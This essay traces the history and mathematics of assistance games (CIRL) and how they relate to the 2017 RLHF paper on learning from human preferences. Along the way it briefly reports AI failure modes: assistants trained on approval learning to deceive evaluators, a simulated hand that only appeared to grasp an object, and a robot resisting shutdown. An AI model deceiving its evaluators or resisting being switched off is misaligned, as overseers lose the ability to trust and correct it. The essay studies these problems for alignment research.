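The authors also differ on how new their approach was. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that others had already explored machine learning with human feedback, linked to several examples, and claimed only to have scaled it up. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that the paper was a small step in a direction that "wasn't explored very much before". That is true of deep reinforcement learning, and perhaps of AI safety research, but academics had been training agents on people's preferences since 2011. Leike may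 have been speaking loosely, or he may have come to the problem through AI safety and thought of the academic papers as belonging to another field.

None of this testimony establishes when the team first read those papers. The authors explain at length why they wanted AI systems to learn from human feedback, but say almost nothing about how they arrived at their method.

Their contacts with Russell's group at Berkeley are a little better documented. Amodei mentioned in July 2017 that OpenAI collaborated to some extent with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and that some of the center's interns had come to OpenAI. None of the six authors is known to have named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a source of the work.

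## The view that assistance games were a source

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, where Christiano was a doctoral student, proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) a year before he and his colleagues posted their paper. CIRL is a game in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. Such games are now called assistance games. None of the 2017 authors seems to have named CIRL as an inspiration, so the case for influence rests on the ideas the two groups shared and how much contact they had.

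Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the model's lead author, described how it began in a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. When Hadfield-Menell was starting his second year as a doctoral student, one of his advisers came back from a year's sabbatical and suggested that they change direction entirely and work on AI alignment. They first tried to write down what the problem was, which led to the paper *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell.

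### Two flaws in learning by watching

Russell had earlier introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which suggests that a robot could help a person by watching them, working out their reward function, and acting on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in this plan.

The first flaw is that the robot would adopt the person's wants as its own. A robot that watches its owner every morning can correctly infer that the owner wants coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee itself. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Hadfield-Menell extended the example to a morning routine. A robot that simply adopted the inferred reward would wash its own face and try to drink coffee, whereas a useful one would make the coffee while its owner washed. This flaw is easy to fix by always giving the robot the objective of increasing the person's reward, which it gets better at as it learns what that reward is.

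The second flaw is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and tell it what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long. The robot might ask what a button does, or try making a cup itself, even if its first few attempts fail. The standard framework doesn't allow any of this, because the person acts and the robot only watches.

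### A game with one payoff

CIRL turns the situation into a game with two players, a human and a robot. The reward at each step is

R(s, h, r; θ)

where s is the state of the world, h is the human's action, r is the robot's action and θ (theta) stands for whatever the human wants. At the start, chance picks a state and a value of θ from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did, and both score the same reward. The robot can base its choices on everything that has happened so far, but not on θ itself.

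Since the human and the robot share the same reward, the designer doesn't have to tell the human to teach or the robot to learn. The human will give up some reward now if this helps the robot get more later, and the robot has the same reason to pay attention or ask questions.

Games in which cooperating players hold private information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player has to allow for everything the other may have seen. In CIRL the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies is equivalent to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see everything. The number of hidden states in that problem is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ, so 100 world states and 10 possible reward functions give 1,000 hidden states. The equivalence also means that the robot can act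 optimally while tracking only the current state and how probable it considers each value of θ.

They acknowledged that the smaller problem can still be very hard. The solution also assumes that the human and the robot follow a plan fixed in advance, but nobody can program the human to do so.

### Paperclips and staples

The paper's most surprising result is that a human can teach a robot better by taking it into account than by acting as if it weren't there, even if the robot assumes it is watching an expert who ignores it.

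Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this with an example in which a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples very slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. A human who thinks only about this turn makes two staples. The robot concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that staples and paperclips are equally valuable and makes 50 of each. These are worth 50, so the human gains 4.1 from the robot's turn after giving up 0.02 on their own.

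The same sacrifice is worthwhile whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, making 92 staples and making 51 of each item are both worth 51. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. The paper concludes that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well rather than demonstrations that earn the most reward.

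### The experiment

Larger problems are too hard to solve exactly, so the team wrote an approximate rule for choosing a demonstration. It first works out which features of the world an expert with the true reward function would encounter on average. It then picks the path with the highest value of

reward of the path − η × (difference from the expert's average features)²

where η sets how much teaching matters compared with earning reward.

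They tested the rule in a simulation of a robot moving around a grid. For the first half, a program playing the human steered the robot while it learned. The robot then started again from a random square and acted alone, using the reward function it had inferred. The team drew 500 random sets of reward parameters for each condition and described the grid with either 3 or 10 features. In their illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that area's location, whereas the teaching path visited both good areas.

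The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. Teaching beat expert demonstration on regret and on two measures of inference accuracy. The F statistic, which compares the effect of the teaching method with unexplained variation, was above 962 for all three measures (p < 0.0001). It would be around 1 if there were no effect. On the two accuracy measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10.

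In a second test, the team varied how competent the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best path.

These results show that teaching works when the teacher knows exactly how the robot learns. No people took part, so the results don't show whether real users would teach this way. The experiment used no comparisons or neural networks. The papers from Paris and Oregon contain far more of the 2017 algorithm's components.

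### Russell's argument against fixed objectives

The argument behind the game is more likely to have been an influence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end by recommending that designers build a machine that is sure to find the right purpose over time, instead of giving it a specific one.

Russell has made this case to many audiences. The AI research society AAAI summarises it in a prize announcement, *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025). He argues that nearly all AI research since the 1950s has assumed that a system is given a fixed objective and optimises it. This works in a laboratory, but a highly capable system with a slightly wrong objective could leave the world in a state that people cannot correct. Russell instead proposes a machine whose only objective is to further human interests, and that is explicitly uncertain what those interests are.

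Russell's *Progress Report* (2020), a review of the first four years of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), divides the proposal into three principles: the machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer, the machine is uncertain what they prefer, and people's behaviour is evidence of their preferences.

Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If it acts immediately, the expected value is 2. If it waits, and the owner switches it off only when the action would be harmful, the expected value is 6. A robot that was certain the action was good would gain nothing by waiting. CHAI researchers analysed this situation in *The Off-Switch Game*. Russell concedes that uncertainty solves only part of the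 problem, since a robot that wrongly becomes certain of what people want can still resist being switched off.

The argument was circulating well before 2017. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cited Russell's 2014 writing on the obstacles to giving machines satisfactory objectives. Their example was a request to cure Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic", which is easy to say but hard to turn into an objective.

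### How the ideas could have travelled

The 2017 team had plenty of opportunities to absorb this argument. In spring 2016, Russell and Anca Dragan taught a graduate course at Berkeley called Human-Compatible AI while Christiano was studying there, though there is no record of whether he attended. That June, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei, Christiano and others, cited both CIRL and the work on the off switch. At least two of the team's six members had therefore come across CIRL a year before the 2017 paper appeared.

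The Berkeley group also read OpenAI's work. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), their follow-up on how to solve the game, cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and OpenAI's post about the boat that circled in a lagoon.

CHAI opened with a five-year grant of $5,555,550, which CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) dates to 29 August. Open Philanthropy, which recommended the grant, named Abbeel and Dragan among Russell's co-investigators and listed value alignment through inverse reinforcement learning first among possible topics. It hoped the center would make it much easier for researchers to discuss and learn about AI safety. The interns who had moved from CHAI to OpenAI by July 2017 were another link between the two organizations.

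Both projects replaced a reward function written in advance with one that the system learned from a person, and both kept the person involved. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell criticised the academic habit of collecting training data, stopping, and then running a test, because developers in practice keep adjusting their systems as their goals and the world change. He thought assistance games would build this continuing oversight into the mathematics. The endless Pong rallies in the 2017 experiments illustrate his point.

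This evidence makes it very likely that Christiano and Amodei knew the Berkeley argument, and plausible that the argument strengthened their interest in learned rewards. It is much weaker evidence that they got the idea from that argument. Christiano had proposed approval-directed agents in 2014 and a learned evaluator in about 2015, before CIRL existed. Russell's public argument is old enough to have influenced him, but they drew different conclusions from the same worry. Russell wanted a machine with a permanent goal of serving people, which had to discover what that goal involved, whereas Christiano started by looking for an agent with no goal beyond doing what its overseer would approve of.

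The language of the 2017 announcement is closer to Christiano's. OpenAI's post included animations of Atari games, each with a bar showing the agent's prediction of how much a human evaluator "would approve of their current behavior". A CIRL researcher would more naturally have described the bar as the agent's estimate of a reward function that the human already knew.

There is also a link outside Berkeley. Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, two of the three people who wrote the Oregon State paper on comparing short clips, also worked on machine assistants. With two colleagues, they described a helper that has to work out a person's hidden goal while assisting them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a special case of CIRL, except that the person is part of the environment and has no reason to teach. But the 2017 team adopted Fern and Tadepalli's comparison of clips rather than their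 work on assistance.

### What CHAI and its members have claimed

CHAI does not claim credit for the 2017 paper in the impact sections of its 2020 progress report, although its progress reports would be the obvious place to do so if it considered the paper a product of its ideas. Those sections cover a newsletter, former students' careers, advice to governments and a workshop that grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020. In the same report, Russell credits CIRL with making it easier for researchers to discuss the alignment of one AI system with one person in technical detail, and with leading to later work on shutdown, overrides and models of human behaviour. He also reports that two frameworks based on assistance games "capture a great many existing frameworks for reward and preference learning".

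Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, repeated an earlier statement that many settings explored by other AI safety groups "can be understood within the assistance-game framework". This is a mathematical claim, and its truth doesn't depend on whether those groups had heard of CHAI. A year later, after ChatGPT had made RLHF famous, Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, called ChatGPT's release a turning point but didn't present its training method as CHAI's work.

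In May 2023, Russell described RLHF to CNN as "just a technical term for saying, 'Good dog!' and 'Bad dog!'" He was simplifying for a general audience, but people seldom describe their own contributions that way, so he may not have considered RLHF one of his.

Hadfield-Menell has been modest about how much CIRL helps anyone build a system. He told AXRP that he meant it as the simplest base case of an assistance game, and that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. They help researchers see what a safe interaction with an advanced system might look like, but they aren't a method for building one. He also thought that existing methods for tracking uncertainty weren't good enough for the systems that worried him most. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he presented CIRL as a new definition of rationality that applies to the person and the machine together instead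 of the machine alone.

The strongest claim on CHAI's behalf comes from Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate there and then joined DeepMind. In a 2023 online discussion, he responded to the suggestion that assistance games had become irrelevant to modern deep learning. Russell had called for the whole field of AI to move away from fixed, programmed reward functions. Shah said that this had since happened through RLHF, "for which a lot of early work was done at CHAI", and that it reflected well on Russell.

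In the same discussion, Shah called chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude "very assistance-flavored" and counted this as a successful prediction. But he thought it unlikely that CHAI's work on CIRL had done much to make them that way.

These two statements are compatible, since one is about CHAI's research on learning from human feedback in general and the other is about CIRL and the form that chatbots took. Neither mentions the 2017 paper. Shah didn't list the early work he had in mind, but CHAI had existed for less than ten months when the paper came out, so much of that work must have come later. For example, CHAI's 2020 report praises research on combining demonstrations with preferences by Dorsa Sadigh, who had worked with Dragan as a doctoral student, but the papers it describes are from 2019 and 2020. Such work may well have helped RLHF develop, but it can't have influenced an algorithm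 from 2017.

Shah also distinguished the question of what an AI system should do from the question of how to get it to do that, which explains why the influence is so hard to trace. He considers assistance games an answer to the first question and deep learning an answer to the second. Christiano and colleagues were mainly working on the second, since they wanted to show that a known kind of learning could work with a practical amount of human feedback.

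### Christiano's doubts about inferring goals

Christiano knew the general approach behind CIRL well and had serious reservations about it. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, from about 2015, he considers a system that observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences and then tries to help, perhaps asking questions along the way. He liked that researchers could start building such systems at once and that people would find them useful. He called the approach "a particularly promising angle on the AI safety problem".

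Christiano objected that people make mistakes. To isolate the difficulty, he imagined a researcher with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every possible situation. The researcher only had to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wanted. Christiano thought even this easy version of the problem was wide open.

A more accurate model, the usual remedy in machine learning, doesn't help here. A perfect model of a chess player predicts all of the player's moves, including the blunders, so a machine that acts on it will play exactly as well as the player. To do better, the machine needs information about which moves were mistakes, and the table of behaviour doesn't label them. It can therefore surpass the person it learns from only if somebody gives it a model of human error, which Christiano says "isn't an afterthought".

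Existing theories of human error were very simple, typically assuming that people choose at random but favour better actions. Christiano thought this could work in a narrow domain, such as driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city or running a company. He doubted that anyone could write down a full account of human irrationality, since that would be about as hard as completely modelling human behaviour.

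Participants in a series of colloquia at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute admired CIRL when it was new but found a similar weakness in it. The robot in CIRL assumes that the human plays the game optimally. Suppose someone wants to solve a puzzle but can't without a hint. The robot assumes that a person who wanted to solve it would, so when the person gives up, it concludes that they never wanted to. If giving a hint has even a slight downside, the robot never offers one.

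Christiano's objection helps to explain why the 2017 experiments asked people to compare clips. To infer rewards from the way people play Atari games, the team would have needed to separate players' aims from their slow reactions and bad habits. Comparing two clips avoids most of this problem, because people only have to recognise good behaviour. The objection still partly applies, because the team's formula for interpreting answers assumes that people choose at random but favour the better option, which is the kind of error model Christiano had criticised. That model was probably adequate for clips of a second or two, where there is little to misunderstand, and he had already said that simple models could work in narrow domains.

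His post therefore counts against the view that CIRL gave him the idea, but it doesn't rule out that research on goal inference influenced him by showing what to avoid. He took goal inference seriously enough to explain at length why it was hard, and the 2017 method avoids much of the difficulty he described.

### Assistance games after 2017

Assistance games might have influenced later RLHF separately, since language-model developers could have picked up ideas from Berkeley that the 2017 team had not used. Lawrence Chan, who began an internship at CHAI in June 2017, is sceptical, writing in a 2026 retrospective on his work there that formalisms like assistance games "never really saw much traction".

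His own project shows one reason. CIRL assumes that people know their own reward function, but someone who has never eaten durian doesn't know whether they will like it. Chan and Hadfield-Menell studied a robot that helps a person who is still learning what they like. The robot's task is much harder in this case because it has to estimate what the person believes as well as what they want. Chan was writing down the first version of the model in the month when Christiano's team published results on Atari games. By the end of August, he could train a robot to help a simulated person choose between slot machines.

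Chan recalled that by 2022 it had become standard to train a reward model on human preferences and then train a neural network against that model. But this was "a much cruder form" of the idea than CIRL had proposed. No human acted alongside the AI, and the method did not explicitly account for people's uncertainty about their own preferences. He concluded that assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and not very fruitful as theory either.

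Russell and Dragan agree about the history but not about the prospects. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), written with Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, they describe assistance games as an alternative to RLHF and acknowledge that researchers had largely dismissed them for complex settings. They argue that RLHF rewards an assistant for whatever evaluators like, so the assistant can learn to deceive them, and that RLHF gives it little reason to ask what the user means. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the user actually wants, so the assistant gains nothing by deceiving the user and can benefit from asking a good question.

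Laidlaw and colleagues ran their test in a version of Minecraft in which an assistant helps to build a house without seeing the plan. The test had more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier studies had used fewer than 20. A standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm failed. Because the assistant didn't know the plan, most of its early attempts at building were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. The researchers did better by separating prediction from action. Their network predicts what the human will do and which actions will be rewarded, and a search procedure uses those predictions to choose what the assistant does.

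A simulated human working alone completed about 71 percent of the house with 200 building actions. Together with the new assistant, it completed about 80 percent and needed only 158 actions of its own. The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions that real players needed.

This success came eight years after the Atari experiments, and it needed a new algorithm even for a small block world. The 2017 team could have drawn encouragement or a way of describing their work from CIRL, but nobody then knew how to solve an assistance game on the scale of Atari. Laidlaw and colleagues now hope to use assistance games instead of RLHF to train language models.

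## Whether the 2017 method is an assistance game

Christiano and colleagues gave one reason for describing their work as an instance of CIRL: in their version of the game, the human can only state preferences. They didn't write the game out, but doing so lets us check which parts of CIRL remain under that restriction.

### Writing down the game

| Part of a CIRL game | Counterpart in the 2017 experiments |
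|---|---|
| State of the world | The game screen or the simulated robot's position |
| Human's actions | Left is better, right is better, tie, can't tell |
| Robot's actions | Joystick moves or joint forces, and the choice of clips to show |
| Hidden parameter θ | The reward function the person has in mind |
| Shared reward | The reward under θ, which depends on the behaviour and not on the answers |
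| Starting probabilities for θ | None stated |
| Human's strategy | The Bradley–Terry formula, with 10 percent of answers random |

Two restrictions turn the general assistance game into the 2017 method. The first limits the human to answering questions. An answer doesn't move the Hopper or change the score in Pong, so it matters only because the robot can learn from it.

The second restriction fixes the human's strategy. In the full game, the human can choose any strategy that helps the pair get more reward, but here the choice formula determines how likely each answer is. The human becomes part of the environment, and their answers give noisy information about θ. The game is then a planning problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Laidlaw and colleagues call this version an assistance POMDP and credit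 the result to a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah, the former CHAI student, and others.

The "robot" in this game has to be the whole training system. A CIRL robot can base its next action on everything the human has done so far. The 2017 policy takes in only observations of its environment, so it never receives the human's answers. Those answers affect it only through the reward model, which changes the scores it trains on.

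### What matches

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already fitted an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, into their framework in a similar way. They described a version of CIRL with a learning phase, followed by a deployment phase in which the robot acts alone. If the human demonstrates the task expertly, as though no robot were watching, the robot's best response is to use inverse reinforcement learning and then act on the reward it infers. A best response is the strategy that yields the most reward given the other player's strategy. Fitting a reward model to comparisons has the same role when the human follows the choice formula.

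They also proved that during deployment, when the robot will learn nothing more about the reward, it should maximise the average of the reward functions it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. If a move is equally likely to be worth 4 or 0, the robot should treat it as worth 2. The 2017 policy trains on the average output of several networks, which is not a defect in a finished agent that will receive no more answers.

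However, the average is crude. Christiano and colleagues rescaled each network's outputs to the same spread before averaging them, so a network that rates two moves almost equally can count as much as one that rates them far apart. Suppose one network rates two moves 0.1 and 0, while another rates them 0 and 2. In a plain average, the second move scores 0.95 higher. If these were the only two moves, rescaling would make the two networks' differences equal in size, and they would cancel out.

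### What a question is worth

Acting on the average of the possible reward functions can be a serious mistake while the human is still answering questions. Suppose a robot gives 60 percent probability to one reward function and 40 percent to another. Each of its two actions is worth +10 under a different function and −10 under the other. Asking the human which function is right reduces the reward by 1.

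If the robot acts immediately, the better action yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If it asks first, it can always choose the right action, and gets 10 − 1 = 9 after a deduction of 1 for asking. Asking is worthwhile as long as the deduction is below 8. If one answer in ten is random, as the 2017 formula assumes, answers are right 95 percent of the time, and asking first still yields 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 − 1 = 8 on average.

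A robot that plays the assistance game optimally asks questions without special instruction, because asking is one of its possible actions and it can foresee that the answer will improve its next choice. The 2017 policy has no such action, and its predicted reward gives no credit for finding something out, so it would take the better action for an average reward of 2. The rest of the training system does ask questions, but its schedule would be the same whether an answer lowered the reward by 1 or 100.

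The system also chooses its questions poorly. Suppose it could instead ask which of two crashes is worse. The robot does not plan to crash, and its reward models are evenly split on the question. The 2017 algorithm measures disagreement by the variance of the predictions, which is p(1 − p) when the models split p to 1 − p. This variance is 0.25 for the crashes and 0.24 for the 60/40 question, so the algorithm would ask about the crashes. The answer would not change what the robot does, so the robot would end up with 2 − 1 = 1.

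These losses matter less in a simulator than in a kitchen. A simulated robot can fall over thousands of times and use up only computing time, and the 2017 team could ask hundreds or thousands of questions. A household robot that gets one chance to cook dinner has much more reason to work out whether a question is worth asking.

The 2017 method also lacks teaching. In CIRL, the shared reward gives the human a reason to choose informative actions, even when other actions would earn more reward immediately. The 2017 contractors didn't know how the algorithm worked and were told to judge what they saw. The authors, who gave the answers for the backflip, could have chosen answers to steer the learning. But the choice formula would still have treated each answer as a plain judgment of two clips, so the system could not have recognised that it was being taught.

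### When learning a reward first is enough

Shah's 2020 paper, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, compares reward learning and assistance as ways of using human feedback. In reward learning, one module works out what people want and another acts on the result. In assistance, a single module does both, so its plans can account for what it is likely to learn later. Shah explained the paper on the podcast TalkRL and said that both models came from earlier work, including CIRL.

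His example is a robot baking a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistive robot can therefore make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants and then add it. A system with two separate modules can't form this plan, because the module that does the baking can't choose to ask Alice.

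Combining the modules also helps a robot ask relevant questions. Shah imagined a household robot that asks its owner when they like to eat, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Every answer would tell it something about the owner's reward function, but a robot that considers what it is likely to do can postpone the question about aliens until their arrival becomes a realistic prospect. An assistive robot can also learn from people's everyday behaviour without asking them anything.

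According to Shah, reward learning is equivalent to a restricted kind of assistance, called two-phase and communicative. In the first phase, the robot interacts with the human and forms a probability distribution over possible reward functions. In the second, it maximises the expected reward and can't ask the human anything more.

The 2017 method comes close to this if all of training counts as the first phase and the finished agent's behaviour as the second. The agent's practice games then serve only to produce clips for people to compare. The method uses an average reward instead of a full probability distribution, but the CIRL result on deployment shows that a correct average would be enough. So Christiano and colleagues were justified in saying their work could be seen as an instance of the framework. But the robot can't plan around future answers, and Shah claims that being able to do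 so is the main advantage of assistance.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field by Kaufmann and colleagues, makes the same distinction. RLHF learns a reward function and then optimises it, whereas an assistance game treats the reward function as an unknown part of the environment. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that separating the two steps lets developers train the reward model with ordinary supervised learning and test it on its own. The agent can also practise on episodes that nobody has judged. The 2017 team needed these advantages because people saw only about half a percent of the Atari agents' experience.

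Shah also distinguished how developers train a system from what the system does once trained. Human feedback could train an agent that behaves like an assistant, asking questions and waiting when that would help. The 2017 agents didn't behave like this, but the limitation came from the tasks and the design of the policy, not from the use of human feedback itself.

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) observes that most methods of learning from feedback implicitly place the person outside the environment. Manipulation becomes possible when the system can actually influence that person. CIRL also differs from these methods by putting the human and the robot in the same environment and giving them the same reward, so the robot gains nothing by fooling the human.

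This protection depends on a good model of the human. The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object is an example. Under the choice formula, the evaluator's approval of the fake grasp is evidence that they wanted the hand there. A robot in an assistance game would draw the same wrong conclusion if it used the same formula. To do better, it would have to allow for the possibility that the evaluator couldn't see properly.

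### What a fuller version needed

AssistanceZero, the 2025 system that Laidlaw and colleagues built for Minecraft, shows how much work it takes to add the parts of an assistance game that the 2017 method lacks. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells with ten types of block, and θ is the complete plan of a house. Both players earn 1 for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong one.

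If the assistant thinks a block has probability p of being right, placing it earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. At 40 percent it loses 0.2, so an assistant that can't yet predict the plan does best to leave the blocks alone. With several adjustments, the standard algorithm built 7 percent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27 percent. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, which Laidlaw and colleagues warn could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

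AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by simulating possible sequences of moves. Simulating a move requires knowing its reward and what will happen next. In an assistance game, both depend on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero has to predict the human's actions and the rewards. Its neural network predicts the rewards by estimating which type of block belongs in each cell.

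The predictions about blocks serve a similar function to the 2017 reward model, but they change as the human builds. When players broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others like them. Once trained, the 2017 agent has no comparable way to take a correction.

Laidlaw and colleagues also needed a realistic model of human behaviour. The 2017 team could use a single formula because people only compared clips, but in Minecraft people walk about, build and react to the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 sessions and tested eight models. Models built only to maximise reward finished at least 96 percent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 percent. Models that only imitated people were too slow, finishing 13 to 18 percent. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and finished 44 percent.

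Using that model in place of the human, the team compared three ways of training an assistant. One assistant learned to predict what a human builder would do, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. Another received further training to imitate a human assistant, a step analogous to supervised fine-tuning, the stage before RLHF in language models.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
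|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistance-game assistant leads in completion by 2.2 to 2.8 percentage points, which is about as large as the uncertainty in its own figure (±2.4 points). The reduction in human effort is much clearer. Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human.

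These results don't show that assistance games beat RLHF, because the team didn't test a full RLHF system. The team explains that researchers usually formulate RLHF as a single-agent problem, citing the 2017 paper as an example, and that the second player in Minecraft makes RLHF hard to apply. They add that people would struggle to judge individual actions, such as whether moving left is more useful than moving up. This second reason applies less to the 2017 method, in which people compared clips of a second or two.

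A team that included Russell and Dragan, two of CIRL's inventors, described the 2017 method as a single-agent problem, while the researchers who developed it wrote that it could be seen as a two-player game. The two descriptions are compatible, because fixing the human's strategy leaves only one agent to make decisions. But most of what Laidlaw and colleagues had to build was for the part of the game that disappears when the human's strategy is fixed.

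The theory has also taken a long time. In 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, presented the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that a human and an assistant play repeatedly. They measure an algorithm's success by how far the human and assistant fall short of the best joint strategy in hindsight.

### What a good fit proves about history

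CHAI claims that its framework covers many other safety groups' work, and Russell repeated this claim in 2022. The claim rests on mathematics of this kind. *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) identifies the work behind it as the assistance POMDP and reward-rational choice, a framework by Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan.

Reward-rational choice treats all human feedback as a roughly sensible choice from a set of options. Someone who compares two clips chooses between two stretches of behaviour. Someone who demonstrates a task chooses from everything they could have done, and someone who switches a robot off chooses that over letting it continue. The 2017 formula is one of the simplest cases. The framework gives researchers a common way to interpret different kinds of feedback, but it dates from 2020, so it organised methods that people had already invented.

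Russell makes an even broader claim in both reports, that CHAI's model of AI is strictly more general than the standard one, in which a machine has a fixed and known objective. In CIRL, for example, if θ can take only one value, the robot has nothing to learn about what the human wants, and if the human also has nothing to do, the game becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Learning backgammon by maximising the chance of winning is then a trivial assistance game. But reinforcement learning is older than the 2016 CIRL paper, so a method can fit the framework without having come from it.

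The academic methods from Paris are another example of the same point, and are closer to the 2017 work. They too have a hidden scoring function, a person who reveals it through comparisons, and a robot that tries to score well. APRIL appeared in 2012, four years before CIRL, yet in one respect it fits the description of an assistance game better than the 2017 algorithm does, because it chooses its next demonstration by how much the expert's response should improve the final policy.

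Hadfield-Menell's description of assistance games helps explain why they cover so many methods. He told AXRP that they let a researcher suppose the person plays one strategy and the robot another, then work out how well the pair does. The 2017 method is one such pair, in which the person answers roughly according to the choice formula and the robot fits a reward and trains on it. Imitation learning is another, and a researcher can analyse either without knowing where it came from.

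Better evidence that the 2017 method drew on CIRL would be a shared feature that the other possible sources lacked, such as a human who deliberately teaches and a robot that interprets the human's behaviour as teaching. The 2017 algorithm has nothing like this. It does have a machine that must learn a reward function from a person, as CIRL does, but inverse reinforcement learning and the work on preferences already had that. The fit with CIRL is therefore to be expected whether or not the 2017 team had read the CIRL paper.

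## What the citations and the dates show

The remark that the 2017 work "could also be seen" as an instance of CIRL was a late addition. The first version of the paper, which Christiano and colleagues posted on 12 June 2017, included the algorithm and its results but did not mention CIRL in the text or references. They posted revisions on 2 July and 13 July, and the 13 July version has the remark.

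### How the paper changed

| Version | Date | Credits Akrour and Wilson? | Mentions CIRL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First online version | 12 June 2017 | Yes | No |
| Third online version | 13 July 2017 | Yes | Yes |
| Conference proceedings | December 2017 | Yes | No |
| Fourth online version | 17 February 2023 | Yes | Yes |

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" credited the academic work from its first version, in June 2017. That version says that the algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as Akrour's group, and it cites Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli.

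CIRL was missing from the 2017 paper even though Amodei and Christiano had cited it a year earlier, in the research agenda for AI safety that they helped to write. There they discussed it as one way to keep a robot from causing unwanted side effects, and added that practical systems were still a long way off. The agenda covered scalable oversight, the problem they went on to work on, in a separate section, so they seem to have thought of CIRL as addressing a different problem. The team also had a link to CIRL through Pieter Abbeel, one of its four authors, who was at OpenAI in 2017.

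The absence of CIRL from the June version is moderate evidence at best that the work wasn't built on it. If a team that had built on a framework would mention it in the first version nine times out of ten, and a team that merely knew of it would do so half the time, then the team that merely knew of it is five times as likely to leave it out. But these figures are guesses, and authors forget things. The June version also cites the 2016 agenda, which in turn cites CIRL.

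The authors haven't explained why they added the remark. A reader may have pointed out the connection. The June acknowledgements don't mention Owain Evans, who had worked with Leike on agents that accept a penalty to see their reward, but later versions thank him for reading a draft. OpenAI was also in touch with CHAI by then. Either contact, or someone unknown, could have prompted the change.

### The conference version

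In December the paper appeared at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, without the remark about CIRL. Lack of space explains this better than a change of mind, because Christiano and colleagues also cut their discussion of COACH, the comparison with Elo ratings, and their estimate of what the computing and the contractors cost. They dropped two of the six figures as well, and missed a cross-reference: the passage on the backflip still refers to a figure by its old number, which now belongs to a chart of Atari results.

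The remark may never have been in the conference text. The authors had to submit that text well before December, and they may have revised it separately from the online version. It includes thanks to Evans, so somebody edited it after 12 June, but that person may not have copied over every change. In any case, the authors didn't abandon the comparison with CIRL, which is still in the version they posted in 2023.

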